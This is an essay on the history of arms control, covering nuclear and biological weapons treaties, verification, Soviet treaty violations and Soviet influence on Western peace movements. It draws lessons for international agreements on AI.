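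The United States and the Soviet Union failed to agree on a freeze of nuclear forces in 1964, but similar talks produced the SALT I agreement in 1972, after satellites had made missile silos easy to count. Mobile missiles were harder to watch. In the early 1980s the United States proposed inspections of missile sites "anytime, anywhere", then realised that it could not accept Soviet inspectors on the same terms. The two sides eventually settled on narrower inspections and signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty in 1987. The inspections included a sensor at one factory that could detect whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the design of other missiles.

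The dispute over weapons inspections in Iraq ended in war. Saddam Hussein had suspended his weapons programmes by 1996, though he planned to resume them once sanctions ended. He still obstructed inspectors because the CIA had placed agents among them and was trying to overthrow him. The office that hid his weapons programmes also ran his bodyguard. American officials took his resistance as evidence that he had weapons. Governments could make the same mistake with AI. If China refused to admit inspectors to a data centre, it would look like cheating even if it only wanted to protect military secrets.

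The arms races in these settings account for almost 40 percent of the world's military spending over two centuries, but that figure doesn't measure how much of that spending better inspections would have saved. Coe and Vaynman show convincingly that fear of inspectors has wrecked agreements that could have helped both sides. It is less clear how often this has happened, because they chose their cases to cover different periods, weapons and states and did not collect every failed negotiation and sort the failures by cause.

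### Dangers to everyone

Coe and Vaynman study weapons that states build against each other. The political scientist Nathan Sears, who thought realism inconsistent about human survival, asked why states do so little about dangers to the whole species. According to his abstract, reproduced in the memorial post *Nathan A. Sears (1987-2023)*, a government may see humanity as under threat and seek joint restraint, or see its own nation as under threat from a rival and try to get ahead. Sears argues that joint action fails when, among the great powers, "fear of 'the Other' outweighs fear of an existential threat". Which view prevails depends on how stable the balance of power is, who has influence at home and what leaders believe about the danger.

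*Against Aschenbrenner* lists ten cases that he considered, including atomic energy, biological weapons and AI, which he studied in depth. Four were full or partial successes: the ozone hole, nuclear winter, nuclear proliferation and biological weapons. In the other six, the great powers never agreed that humanity's survival required extraordinary action. These were international control of atomic energy, the prohibition of nuclear weapons, global warming, the later "climate emergency", biodiversity loss and AI.

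Which cases count as successes is open to dispute. Belfield (2023), a Cambridge colleague of Sears, doubts in his tribute *Nathan Sears* that the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 was a success, because the Soviet Union secretly broke it. He also suggests adding the limits on anti-ballistic missiles as a success. With both changes, there would still be four successes, but out of eleven cases.

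Rivalry explains these results less well than Sears thought. All four of the successes he counts date from the Cold War, when the United States and the Soviet Union had thousands of nuclear warheads aimed at each other, while most of the failures came later. How much states had to give up may explain more. Chemical companies could develop substitutes for the gases that damage the ozone layer, but in 1990 nobody had a cheap substitute for coal and oil. President Nixon had given up American biological weapons in 1969, before negotiators finished the convention. Sears's explanation is also partly circular, since great powers that agree a danger is urgent are already close to acting on it together.

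Matthew Rendall's *Macrosecuritisation failure and technological lock-in* (2026) builds on Sears's work to explain why states built nuclear weapons and then kept them. When the bomb was new, leading scientists and many politicians wanted international control, but Truman was only half persuaded and Stalin seems never to have considered it. By the time most people recognised the danger, governments had built their defences around the bomb, and giving it up had become difficult. Rendall summarises the article in a forum post, *My new article on how x-risky technology gets locked in*.

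Rendall's second explanation is that nuclear weapons seem to make major wars rarer while making the next one far worse. Each generation enjoys the peace and leaves most of the risk to later generations. If deterrence had a 1 percent chance of failing each year, a president in office for eight years would face only about an 8 percent chance of seeing it fail. In polls from the 1980s, many Americans said they thought a nuclear war might kill them, but few called it one of the country's biggest problems, because it seemed distant and they thought they could do nothing about it.

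This second explanation doesn't require a rival, since leaders can postpone action because the disaster will probably happen to somebody else. *Obstacles to Macrosecuritization of Global Threats* (Uchaev and Kvartalnov, 2024) also uses people's ideas about time to explain failures over nuclear weapons and climate. Rendall thinks the pattern could recur with AI if the risk in any one year always looked small. The explanation would fit AI badly if Amodei were right that the danger could arrive within a year, because today's leaders would then suffer the consequences of waiting.

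### Agreements that ask for little

States keep most of the treaties they sign, and supporters of cooperation often take this as a good sign. George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom argued in a 1996 article, "Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?", that high compliance with few punishments may show only that states avoid signing deep agreements. They measured the depth of an agreement by how far it made states depart from what they would have done without it. A government that promises to keep doing what it already does will comply perfectly. States can gain more by cheating on a deeper agreement, so stronger punishment is needed to prevent it.

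Coe and Vaynman's formula leads to a similar conclusion. A treaty that limited each country to a hundred nuclear weapons would need less monitoring than one that abolished them, because a few hidden bombs would give a cheater much less advantage over rivals with a hundred each than over rivals with none.

SALT I was fairly shallow. It froze the number of missile launchers but not the number of warheads on each missile, and both countries kept adding warheads. Maurer (2018), in *The Purposes of Arms Control*, argues that governments have used arms control to seek military advantage as well as stability and disarmament, and that the Nixon administration pursued all three in negotiating the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972. So a government that signs an arms limit may still be seeking the relative gains that realists expect it to want.

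The hawkish National Institute for Public Policy (2026) goes further, mocking academics who assume that "opponents with hostile designs actually are willing to limit the capabilities they deem critical". It cites the strategist Colin Gray, who held that arms control is available only to states that don't need it.

The INF Treaty is hard to reconcile with Gray's view. The United States and the Soviet Union were still enemies when they signed it, and it abolished a whole class of missiles, including some of their newest. The Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846, so Moscow accepted deeper cuts in exchange for removing American missiles that could reach Soviet territory in minutes. But treaties this deep were rare. Wolfsthal (2020), in *Why Arms Control?*, writes that verified agreements, along with a good deal of luck, arguably kept the arms race from getting worse.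 Even a shallow treaty can reduce danger if it stops both sides from building something they would rather not pay for.

### From the Baruch Plan to smallpox

In June 1946 the financier Bernard Baruch presented an American plan to the United Nations. An international authority would own or control every dangerous stage of atomic energy, from uranium mines to reactors, and no great power could veto the punishment of a violator. Once the system was working, the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of those it had. The Soviet Union wanted a ban and the destruction of existing bombs first, and controls later. It abstained when a UN commission approved the plan that December, and the plan went no further.

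The danger was only partly visible. Everyone knew what had happened to Hiroshima and Nagasaki, but nobody yet had enough bombs to threaten human survival, and the first hydrogen bomb was six years away. Checking compliance would have required foreign inspectors in mines and factories throughout the Soviet Union, one of the world's most closed countries. The United States also stood to gain more than the Soviet Union. It would have kept its bombs during the transition and its knowledge afterwards, while the Soviet Union would have had to stop a bomb project that Stalin had made a priority the year before. Better terms might not have persuaded Stalin, if Rendall is right that he never considered international control.

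The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 succeeded with a much narrower aim. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union agreed to stop nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, after an earlier pause in testing had collapsed. People could see the harm from testing, because fallout from an American test in 1954 had poisoned the crew of a Japanese fishing boat and scientists had found radioactive strontium in children's teeth. Each side could detect tests in the air from outside the other's territory. The treaty gave neither superpower much advantage over the other, because both could keep testing underground. Together they carried out more than a thousand underground tests after signing.

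Negotiators had also tried to ban underground tests, which were harder to tell apart from earthquakes. The United States wanted at least seven inspections a year on Soviet territory, but Nikita Khrushchev, who suspected that inspectors would spy, would allow no more than three. The two governments therefore banned only the tests they could monitor from outside. The comparison between the two kinds of test supports Coe and Vaynman's argument better than most because it involves the same governments in the same year, although soldiers and weapons designers in both countries also wanted to keep testing.

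The United States and the Soviet Union both backed the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, which placed most of its burden on other countries. It allowed the five states that had already tested nuclear weapons to keep them, while the other parties promised not to acquire any. The danger was easy to imagine, and President Kennedy had warned in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have the bomb by the 1970s. International inspectors checked civilian nuclear plants in countries without the bomb, so the two powers could enforce the rule without exposing their own bases to each other.

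Both superpowers gained from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and neither clearly gained more than the other. The Soviet Union particularly wanted to stop West Germany from acquiring nuclear weapons, and the United States did not want its allies to start nuclear wars of their own. Cameron (2020) argues in *What History Can Teach* that the two used arms control to contain challenges to their joint dominance, partly because they feared that losing it would make war between them more likely. Coe and Vaynman titled an earlier article on the subject "Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime". The superpowers described the treaty as a benefit to mankind, but it also kept them dominant, a pattern Carr would have recognised. Still, the treaty has achieved much of its stated purpose, since only nine countries have nuclear weapons today. India, Pakistan and Israel built theirs without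 joining it, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003.

Smallpox was an easier problem for the United States and the Soviet Union. Viktor Zhdanov, the Soviet deputy health minister, proposed in 1958 that the World Health Organization eradicate the disease. An American doctor, D. A. Henderson, led the intensified campaign that began in 1967, when smallpox was still killing about two million people a year. The Soviet Union donated more than a billion doses of vaccine, and the United States sent money and staff. The last natural case occurred in Somalia in 1977.

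The danger of smallpox was visible in the scars it left on survivors. Health workers could check progress by looking for new cases, and a government had little to gain by hiding an outbreak that would spread to its own people. Both superpowers benefited because they could stop vaccinating once the disease was gone, and neither had to give up a weapon or a military advantage to take part. Even so, the Soviet military kept preparing smallpox as a weapon, and eradication made that weapon more dangerous by leaving new generations without immunity.

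### How far the record applies to AI

Rival powers rarely cooperate against common dangers, and usually only within narrow limits. In these cases, the danger was easy to see or imagine, and the superpowers either could detect cheating without exposing their secrets or had little reason to cheat. The agreements left neither superpower clearly weaker than the other, and both could usually continue the activity they cared about most. A visible danger was not enough by itself; fallout did not lead to a ban on underground tests.

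With so few cases, it is hard to tell which condition matters most. Nearly every condition was unfavorable to the Baruch Plan, so its failure cannot show which obstacle was decisive. Several of the agreements also involved the same two governments during the same forty years, so they are less independent than they look. The ban on testing in the air and the INF Treaty suggest that reliable monitoring can matter more than an exactly equal bargain, but two examples are a weak basis for a rule.

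AI differs from most of these weapons because companies earn money from it and ordinary people use it. It resembles the aircraft of the 1930s more than battleships. Coe and Vaynman note in passing that the interwar powers could have avoided the problem of inspecting mechanised armies by banning all motor vehicles, including civilian ones. Violations would have been easy to spot, but the economic cost might have been too high. Two governments that limited all large data centres because they couldn't tell dangerous work from harmless work would face the same difficulty.

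The danger from AI is also harder to see than nuclear fallout, which left radioactive strontium in children's teeth. Even the July attack on Hugging Face left nothing comparable. A moratorium on superintelligence would resemble the Baruch Plan because one country is ahead, checking compliance may require access to secret sites, and the worst harm is still a prediction. Joint work on methods for testing AI models would be more like the smallpox campaign, since each country could use the results at home and neither would have to stop building AI.

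## Have rivals exploited restraint?

Realists who argue that rivals exploit restraint can cite four cases in which Moscow broke or abandoned a limit. It resumed nuclear testing in 1961 after a pause of almost three years, built biological weapons in breach of a treaty it had signed, put a large radar where another treaty forbade it, and, after the Cold War, tested a missile that the INF Treaty prohibited. In two other cases, the United States held back first, and its rival either did the same or gained little from refusing. One of these also concerns biological weapons, so both sides can cite that history.

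### The testing pause

The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped nuclear tests in late 1958, without a treaty, while their diplomats negotiated a permanent ban in Geneva. In December 1959 President Eisenhower said the United States was free to resume, though it would give notice first. The Soviet Union said it would not test unless the Western powers did. Each side relied on detecting the other's tests from abroad, without inspectors. According to Project Syndicate's *Nuclear Lessons Unlearned*, the pause was fragile from the start because weapons establishments were pushing hard to test again.

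On 30 August 1961 the Soviet Union announced that it would resume nuclear testing, and two days later it did. Khrushchev had vowed for months not to, according to Time's *Nikita Khrushchev* (1961). By 17 September American instruments had detected eleven Soviet tests, according to a newspaper report in Papers Past. Such a series takes months to prepare, so Soviet engineers were almost certainly preparing it while diplomats were still negotiating. In October the Soviet Union exploded the largest bomb in history, at about fifty megatons.

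Moscow had announced the breach, so Washington did not have to discover it. The United States tested underground on 15 September, two weeks after the first Soviet explosion, but needed until April 1962 to begin a large series in the atmosphere. This gave the Soviet Union a head start of some months. In the Office of the Historian's *Special National Intelligence Estimate, SNIE 11–11–61* (1961), American intelligence agencies judged it "very unlikely" that development tests could produce usable weapons in time to affect Soviet strength over the next few months. They did not estimate the longer-term gain.

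Khrushchev's motives remain disputed. He blamed Western threats of war over Germany and said he had resumed testing "with an aching heart", according to Realtime1960s' *Khrushchev Blames West for Soviet Nuclear Tests*. The intelligence agencies gave more weight to Soviet generals who wanted tests, and noted that Moscow had shown no interest in a ban since the spring. Both explanations may be true, since the Berlin crisis made it easier for the generals to get the tests they wanted. Either way, the Soviet Union gained by preparing to resume testing before announcing it, and the United States could have reduced that gain by keeping its own test crews ready.

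### Biological weapons

On 25 November 1969 President Nixon ended the American biological weapons programme without asking the Soviet Union for anything in return. He kept research on defences such as vaccines. His government thought the weapons had little military use, and it had nuclear weapons to deter an attack. The United States destroyed its stocks in 1971 and 1972.

Britain proposed a treaty against biological weapons. The Soviet Union opposed it at first but changed its position in 1971. Leitenberg (2014), in *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*, records that American and Soviet negotiators then removed the British draft's ban on research and its system of on-site inspection. Governments signed the Biological Weapons Convention in April 1972, and it took effect in March 1975.

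At the end of 1971, while the Soviet Union was negotiating this treaty, the Communist Party's Central Committee approved a massive expansion of the Soviet biological weapons programme. The programme grew to between 40 and 50 facilities, many of them belonging to Biopreparat, which posed as part of the civilian biotechnology industry. At least seven or eight plants were kept ready to make thousands of tons of biological agents within a year of an order. Soviet scientists used genetic engineering to try to make bacteria and viruses deadlier, hardier or resistant to antibiotics, and by 1990 the military had validated 13 agents in tests.

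Western governments suspected that the Soviet Union had a biological weapons program but had little proof. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people, and Soviet officials blamed tainted meat. The proof came in 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed one of the program's main laboratories, defected to Britain. The American and British governments protested in the spring of 1990, and Biopreparat helped write the Soviet reply. According to a University of Maryland presentation (2013), Kanatjan Alibekov, a senior Biopreparat official, delivered the reply to Victor Karpov, the deputy foreign minister, who told him he knew that "none of what is written here is true."

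By Leitenberg's count, American and British leaders and officials raised the matter as many as fifteen times over the next fourteen months, without success. Mikhail Gorbachev knew about the programme and repeatedly denied that it existed. Boris Yeltsin admitted it in 1992, but Russia's three main military laboratories are still closed to outsiders, and Vladimir Putin's government has again claimed that the work was purely defensive.

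The Soviet biological weapons program is the strongest example for the exploitation objection. The United States gave up biological weapons unconditionally, and the Soviet Union promised to do the same, then cheated for about twenty years. But it is hard to find anything the Soviet Union gained. Its delivery systems were sprayers and small bombs for aircraft that could not reach any part of the United States except Alaska. Leitenberg found no evidence of the biological warheads for intercontinental missiles that others have reported. In 1990 the actual stocks still contained no genetically modified strains.

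Secrecy also took away much of the weapons' value. A government can't deter an enemy with a weapon it denies having, or trade it away in negotiations. Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, thinks Soviet planners accepted this loss because they hoped to surprise the enemy in a war. They could use disease against the survivors of a nuclear exchange, or against ports and airfields in Europe. Scientists who had worked on the programme often told interviewers that China was the target.

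NATO countries were badly prepared for a biological attack, so the Soviet programme could have killed enormous numbers of people. The Soviet Union got no visible advantage from it in peacetime, but nobody knows what would have happened in a war. American biological weapons would have made little difference to that danger. The United States could already retaliate with nuclear weapons, and soldiers and civilians needed vaccines, drugs and better intelligence to protect them against plague. Nixon had given up none of these.

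### Why Moscow cheated

The Soviet programme dated from 1928, so Nixon's decision did not create it. Zilinskas largely credits its expansion to Yuri Ovchinnikov, an ambitious biochemist who wanted Soviet biology to catch up with the West. Stalin and Khrushchev had suppressed genetics for years, and Ovchinnikov thought only the armed forces could get him the money to rebuild it. He is supposed to have said that nobody in the Central Committee would pay for ten new drugs, "but offer one weapon and you'll get full support." The remark may be apocryphal, but Carus, in a review of Leitenberg and Zilinskas's history of the programme, also describes biologists using military interest to get funding. Realists usually treat a state as a single actor seeking power or security, but part of the motive here was a scientist's wish for better laboratories.

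Ovchinnikov's ally in the army was General Yefim Smirnov, who ran the older programme. Some officers considered biological weapons useless, and Zilinskas thinks the American renunciation may have strengthened their case. Smirnov probably answered that the Americans had lied and moved the work to universities and private companies. When Soviet officials toured former American weapons laboratories in August 1972, the health minister complained that the visit was superficial. This account is partly conjecture, because the Soviet records of the decision remain secret and the scientists who talked to historians were not senior enough to see them.

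The United States had also given the Soviet Union a reason for distrust. From 1965 the FBI and the US Army fed Soviet intelligence false information about American chemical and biological research. After Nixon's announcement they had a double agent claim that the United States was secretly continuing its weapons programme. The National Security Council and the CIA learned of this only in early 1971, and the messages stopped by mid-year.

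Historians disagree about whether this deception mattered. According to Bangor Daily News' *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012), Leitenberg and Zilinskas wrote that it may have led to the huge expansion of Soviet work on anthrax. Two years later, Leitenberg concluded from his interviews that it had not affected the decision to violate the convention. The deception could have increased anthrax production without causing the violation. Even so, the United States had stopped, while one of its agencies was telling the Soviet Union that it hadn't.

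### A radar and a missile

The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 required each superpower to put new early-warning radars on the edge of its territory, facing outward, to keep either from using them to guide a nationwide missile defence. In 1983 American satellites found a huge radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, more than 450 miles from the nearest border and pointed across Soviet territory. A press report in the CIA's files, *Siberian Radar Facility Called Most Serious ABM Violation*, describes the fear in Washington that the Soviet Union was preparing the nationwide defence the treaty prohibited.

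Moscow said the radar was for tracking objects in space, but in a December 1986 note published by the National Security Archive, the Soviet arms control official Vitaly Katayev wrote that it "indeed contradicts" the treaty. Still, the Soviet Union was probably not building the defence that Americans feared. In September 1989 Foreign Minister Eduard Shevardnadze told his American counterpart that it was an early-warning radar, built at that site for convenience and to save money, according to Arms Control Wonk (2019). A month later he publicly conceded the violation. Soviet workers had begun to dismantle the radar by May 1990, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Big Radar Station Being Dismantled* (1990). It had never gone into service, and for years it had been an obstacle to a treaty on strategic weapons that Gorbachev wanted.

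The INF violation lasted longer. The treaty prohibited land-based missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres but allowed the same missiles on ships and aircraft. Its inspections ended in 2001. The Arms Control Association reported that American officials believed Russia began flight-testing a forbidden cruise missile in 2008. They raised it with Moscow in 2013, accused Russia publicly in July 2014, and confirmed in March 2017 that Russia had begun to deploy the missile. Dan Coats, then director of national intelligence, said in 2018 that Russia had disguised the tests by flying the missile a long way from a fixed launcher, which the treaty allowed for missiles meant for ships, and then a shorter distance from a mobile one.

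Russia denies the violation and accuses the United States of its own. According to the U.S. State Department (2018), Russia admitted the missile existed only after Washington published its name, and then claimed that its range was under 500 kilometres. Outsiders have to rely largely on American intelligence, since neither government has released internal records like those that settled the argument over Krasnoyarsk. Russian leaders had a plausible motive for a violation, having complained since 2007 that the treaty denied them missiles that several nearby countries possessed.

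The missile gave Russia a mobile weapon that was hard to find, though its ships and aircraft could already strike many of the same targets. In return, Russia lost a treaty that had kept comparable American missiles out of Europe. The United States withdrew from the treaty in August 2019 and tested its own land-based cruise missile the same month.

### The withdrawals of 1991

On 27 September 1991 President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would withdraw its short-range nuclear weapons from foreign bases and from its ships. He invited the Soviet Union to do the same, and Gorbachev announced similar steps eight days later. Bush and Yeltsin added more cuts in January 1992. Koch's *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives of 1991-1992* calls the measures "unilateral-reciprocal" because Bush acted before he had an answer. The American nuclear stockpile fell by half between 1990 and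 1994, partly because of these announcements.

Corin points out in *Presidential Nuclear Initiatives* that the promises were not legally binding and nobody could verify them. Bush could take the risk because he was giving up little. Conventional weapons could now do most of what the short-range nuclear ones were for, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Bush Acted to Help Gorbachev Control A-Arms*, and American officials were more afraid that a collapsing Soviet Union would lose control of its warheads. Gorbachev had his own reasons to agree, since Bush was taking up proposals Gorbachev had made years earlier, as the National Security Archive (2016) shows. Fuhrmann and Early think in *Following START* that these circumstances alone do not explain the American decision, which also depended on Bush's personal willingness to take risks.

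Neither side took obvious advantage of the other, but the case is limited evidence that rivals won't exploit restraint. Western governments never confirmed how far Russia kept its promises, and American estimates still put its arsenal at between 1,000 and 2,000 short-range warheads. The Soviet Union was also three months from its end, so it was poorly placed to exploit American restraint.

### Cheating and concealment

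| Case | Promise | Means of checking | Moscow's conduct | Moscow's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing pause, 1958–61 | Informal pause | Detection from abroad, weak for underground tests | Open resumption | Some months' head start |
| Nixon's renunciation, 1969 | None from Moscow | None agreed | Support for a treaty, secret expansion | Little visible |
| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | Binding ban | No inspections | About 20 years of secret violation | None visible in peacetime |
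| Krasnoyarsk radar, 1980s | Binding limit on location | Satellites | Violation, then dismantling | None |
| INF missile, from 2008 | Binding ban | Satellites and intelligence; inspections over | Violation, by American accounts | A useful but not decisive weapon |
| Withdrawals, 1991–92 | Political pledges | None agreed | Similar pledges and large cuts | None obvious |

Moscow broke or abandoned its commitment in four of these cases, but none of these violations gave it a large and lasting advantage over the United States. Realists cite these cases because Moscow cheated, so the frequency of cheating among them means little. The table also omits any undiscovered violations, which might have benefited Moscow most. It includes no Chinese cases, so it is better evidence about Moscow than about how Beijing would behave.

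The biological programme fits the idea that rivals cheat mainly when nobody can check and the forbidden thing is easy to hide. A weapons laboratory looks much like a vaccine laboratory, and the treaty had no inspectors. The INF missile fits fairly well too, because Russia began testing it after inspections had ended and could pass it off as a legal missile.

Ease of concealment doesn't explain the other cases well. The Soviet Union set off a fifty-megaton explosion and built a radar thirty storeys high, though it could hide neither. In 1991 Gorbachev agreed to withdraw nuclear artillery shells, even though they are small and nobody was checking, only months after he had been lying to Bush about biological weapons. He behaved differently under two commitments that were both hard to verify. One likely reason is that he wanted the shells under safer control anyway, while his generals wanted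 to keep the biological programme and habitually lied to him about it.

The violations that were easiest to hide lasted longest, but concealment is a weaker explanation of whether rivals cheated at all. Moscow announced its return to testing, and satellites found the radar years before it could have worked. By contrast, the United States took about five years from the first missile tests to confront Russia, and Pasechnik defected seventeen years after the biological convention was signed.

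The United States could survive even a delay of seventeen years because nothing the Soviet Union built in that time removed America's ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons. None of the violations in the table produced the lasting gain that the exploitation argument requires. A government that secretly developed AI capable of disabling a rival's nuclear forces might be the first to achieve such a gain.

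## Soviet influence on Western peace movements

The Soviet Union encouraged Western citizens to demand restraint from their governments while it was breaking some of its own commitments. Realists treat this history as a warning about the shared-risk framing, because the Soviet Union kept arming while it appealed to the survival of all mankind. A rival could do the same with AI, and people who repeated its appeal might never realize they were helping it.

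The practice began under Stalin. In November 1949, three months after the first Soviet atomic test, the party official Mikhail Suslov told a meeting of European communist parties that a peace front had arisen to "save mankind from another world war". The meeting instructed the parties to recruit trade unions, religious groups, scientists, writers and even sports clubs, according to Romerstein's *The World Peace Council and Soviet "Active Measures"*. In March 1950 the World Peace Council launched the Stockholm Appeal, a petition for an absolute ban on atomic weapons under strict international control. Its organisers later claimed 500 million signatures. The United States had about 300 atomic bombs at the time and the Soviet Union only a few, so the Americans would have given up far more under an immediate ban. In June 1950 North Korea invaded South Korea, and the council took the North's side.

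Herbert Romerstein, who investigated Soviet operations for Congress, called the people who joined the council "political idiots". But many people signed the petition because they feared an atomic war, and they were right that it would kill enormous numbers of people.

### The apparatus and its budget

Soviet officials used the term "active measures" for covert or deceptive operations meant to influence opinion and policy abroad. The Politburo approved the main campaigns. The International Department of the party's Central Committee, with a staff of about 300, guided foreign communist parties and directed front organisations that posed as independent groups. Service A of the KGB handled forgeries, planted articles and other covert work. The State Department's *Soviet Influence Activities* (1987) describes this division of work.

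The World Peace Council was the largest Soviet front. France expelled it in 1951 and Austria in 1957, and it settled in Helsinki in 1968. In *The KGB's Magical War for 'Peace'*, a *Reader's Digest* article, Barron (1982) writes that the council did not object when the Soviet Union broke the pause in nuclear testing in 1961 or invaded Czechoslovakia in 1968, and that it endorsed the invasion of Afghanistan.

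The KGB's Service A was small, growing from about 50 officers at headquarters in 1975 to 80 in 1985, according to *What's Old Is New Again*, a 2022 article in the *Texas National Security Review*. But the KGB also told its political officers abroad to spend about a quarter of their time on active measures. Ladislav Bittman, a disinformation officer from the Soviet bloc who defected to the United States, said he looked for existing divisions in Western countries and tried to widen them, rather than create a big lie out of nothing, which people were unlikely to believe. If his account is typical, the presence of Soviet agents around a Western protest is weak evidence of who started it.

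Estimates of Soviet propaganda spending are easily mistaken for estimates of spending on peace movements. *Moscow and the Peace Offensive* (1982), an American paper hostile to the peace movement, cites a CIA estimate that Moscow spent the equivalent of $3.3 billion a year on propaganda. That figure included the news agency TASS and Radio Moscow, which broadcast for 2,022 hours a week in 82 languages. In the breakdown that the CIA gave Congress in 1980, most of the money went to newspapers, news agencies and Radio Moscow, and about $63 million went to international front organisations.

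*Soviet Involvement in the West European Peace Movement*, an undated CIA paper from the early 1980s, estimates that the US government would have to spend over $100 million to duplicate the Soviet campaign against the neutron bomb. This figure doesn't show how much money reached any Western group. Some of the Soviet support was public. Vadim Zagladin, a Central Committee official, told the Austrian press in an interview how the Soviet Peace Fund helped Western peace groups.

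### The neutron bomb

The neutron bomb was a small nuclear warhead that killed mainly by radiation and caused less blast and heat damage than other nuclear weapons. American planners wanted it as a defense against a Soviet tank attack on West Germany. By Barron's figures, about 20,000 Soviet tanks faced 7,000 NATO tanks there.

The American journalist Walter Pincus started the controversy in early June 1977, when he reported in the *Washington Post* that funds for the warhead were hidden in a public works bill. Other American newspapers soon criticised the weapon, and *Pravda* joined in on 19 June. In July, after the Senate had approved the money, one Soviet front after another protested, and the World Peace Council announced a week of action covering the anniversaries of the bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki. Twenty-eight communist parties jointly called for a ban.

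The campaign was most successful in the Netherlands. The Dutch Communist Party started a movement called "Stop the Neutron Bomb" in August and attracted pacifists and churchgoers, many of whom did not know who had organised it. By March 1978 the movement had collected more than a million signatures and brought over 40,000 people onto the streets of Amsterdam. Leonid Brezhnev, the Soviet leader, had meanwhile written to every West European head of government in NATO. On 7 April President Jimmy Carter announced that he would not produce the weapon for the time being.

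*Moscow and the Peace Offensive* counts this as a victory for Soviet propaganda, but Carter had other reasons. He disliked the weapon, and he wanted European governments to ask for it publicly, which they were reluctant to do. Some opposition also came from politicians Moscow did not control. Egon Bahr, a leader of West Germany's governing Social Democrats, called the bomb "a symbol for the perversion of human thinking" the same month the Soviet fronts began their protests. The Soviet campaign probably made it harder for European governments to support the weapon, especially in the Netherlands, but nobody can say whether Carter would have decided differently without it. Moscow's gain did not last, because President Ronald Reagan ordered production of the warhead in 1981.

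### The campaign against NATO's missiles

In the late 1970s the Soviet Union began deploying the SS-20, a mobile missile that could reach any city in Western Europe. NATO decided in December 1979 to station 572 American missiles in Europe from 1983, and offered to negotiate in the meantime. Brezhnev had started his campaign against the American missiles two months before the decision, with a speech in East Berlin that mixed proposals with threats.

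In November 1980, participants at a meeting in Krefeld called on the West German government to withdraw its consent to the American missiles. The Krefeld Appeal contained no demands on the Soviet Union and did not mention its SS-20 missiles. The German Peace Union, a small party close to the West German Communists, did much of the organising. East Germany secretly financed the party, which could no longer pay its staff when the money stopped in late 1989. The organisers counted more than four million signatories.

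The four million signatories could not all have been followers of the Communists, who won about 0.2 percent of the vote in the 1980 federal election. Most had their own reasons to fear a nuclear war on German soil. But the organisers had written a text that placed demands on only one side, and everyone who signed it lent support to those demands, so Moscow could benefit from the signatures without recruiting the people who gave them.

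East German intelligence also helped Generals for Peace, a group of retired NATO officers that appeared in 1981. Gerhard Kade, an academic who helped set it up, was working for the East Germans, and their spy chief Markus Wolf later wrote that his service had helped pay for it. This doesn't show that the officers knew where the money came from or said what the East German government wanted. Gert Bastian, the best-known German member, had left the West German army over the missiles and had also backed the Krefeld Appeal. In May 1983 he and Petra Kelly of the Green Party demonstrated in the centre of East Berlin for disarmament in both blocs, and East German police detained them.

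The CIA paper gives other examples of Soviet effort. Moscow told West European Communists to make the missiles their main concern. Denmark expelled a Soviet diplomat for infiltrating peace groups. The analysts also suspected the West German Communist Party of posting a forged official notice in Bonn about the transport of weapons through the city.

Yet the CIA analysts concluded that communist infiltration, funding and influence were "secondary factors" in the movement. They thought strong anti-nuclear movements would probably have developed anyway in every country due to receive the missiles, except possibly Italy, where the Communist Party was powerful. They also judged that the largest demonstrations owed more to non-communist organisers than to Moscow's allies. The CIA was working for an administration that wanted to deploy the missiles and publicly blamed Moscow for the protests, so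 it had little reason to play down the Soviet role.

The campaign failed in its main purpose of stopping the missile deployment. Hundreds of thousands of West Germans demonstrated in October 1983, but voters in West Germany and Britain had already elected governments that supported deployment. The West German parliament approved the missiles on 22 November, and the first ones arrived within days. Soviet negotiators then walked out of the talks in Geneva.

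### The American freeze

Unlike the Krefeld Appeal, the American movement demanded that both superpowers stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons, and that each verify the other's compliance. The arms researcher Randall Forsberg proposed this freeze in 1980. On 12 June 1982 more than 500,000 people demonstrated for it in New York.

Barron accepted that most supporters were patriotic and sincere, but he called the nuclear freeze a KGB campaign that had "induced millions upon millions" to make common cause with Moscow. The White House read his article before it went on sale. A memo of 23 September in the Reagan Library's *Soviet "Active Measures" and the Freeze* (1982) warned the national security adviser that the article would name eight members of Congress who had helped the World Peace Council's president promote his campaign in the United States, and an advance copy followed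 the next day. In November Reagan told reporters that foreign agents had helped to instigate the movement.

The House Intelligence Committee had questioned the FBI and the CIA about Soviet active measures that summer. When it released the testimony in December, its Democratic chairman, Edward Boland, said the hearings had produced "no evidence that the Soviets direct, manage or manipulate the nuclear freeze movement". The *Wall Street Journal* attacked him in an editorial. The Reagan administration kept the editorial, which is now part of the Reagan Library's *Soviet "Active Measures" and the Freeze 1983* (1983).

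Both sides could quote the testimony of Edward O'Malley of the FBI. He said KGB officers had asked contacts in the peace movement to report on meetings, help plan demonstrations and hand out leaflets. Members of the American Communist Party and of the US Peace Council, a branch of the World Peace Council, had helped organise the New York demonstration. According to the FBI, the Peace Council had tried to direct the protest at the United States instead of the Soviet Union. But O'Malley said he would not attribute the large turnout to communist groups.

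The *Journal* argued that Boland had denied something nobody had alleged, although Reagan had come close to alleging it a month earlier. Its editors also saw no banners in New York about the Soviet occupation of Afghanistan, and concluded that the communists had succeeded in diverting attention from Moscow. The missing banners are weak evidence of manipulation, since people at a demonstration about nuclear weapons usually carry banners on that subject. The editors conceded that the movement would have existed without communist initiative.

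In January 1983 Kenneth deGraffenreid of the National Security Council staff advised that Reagan say no more on the subject. He supplied a talking point in case reporters raised it, which quoted O'Malley on the KGB's activities but left out O'Malley's comments on the turnout. An FBI report that became public that March found that the Soviet Union neither dominated nor directly controlled the American movement.

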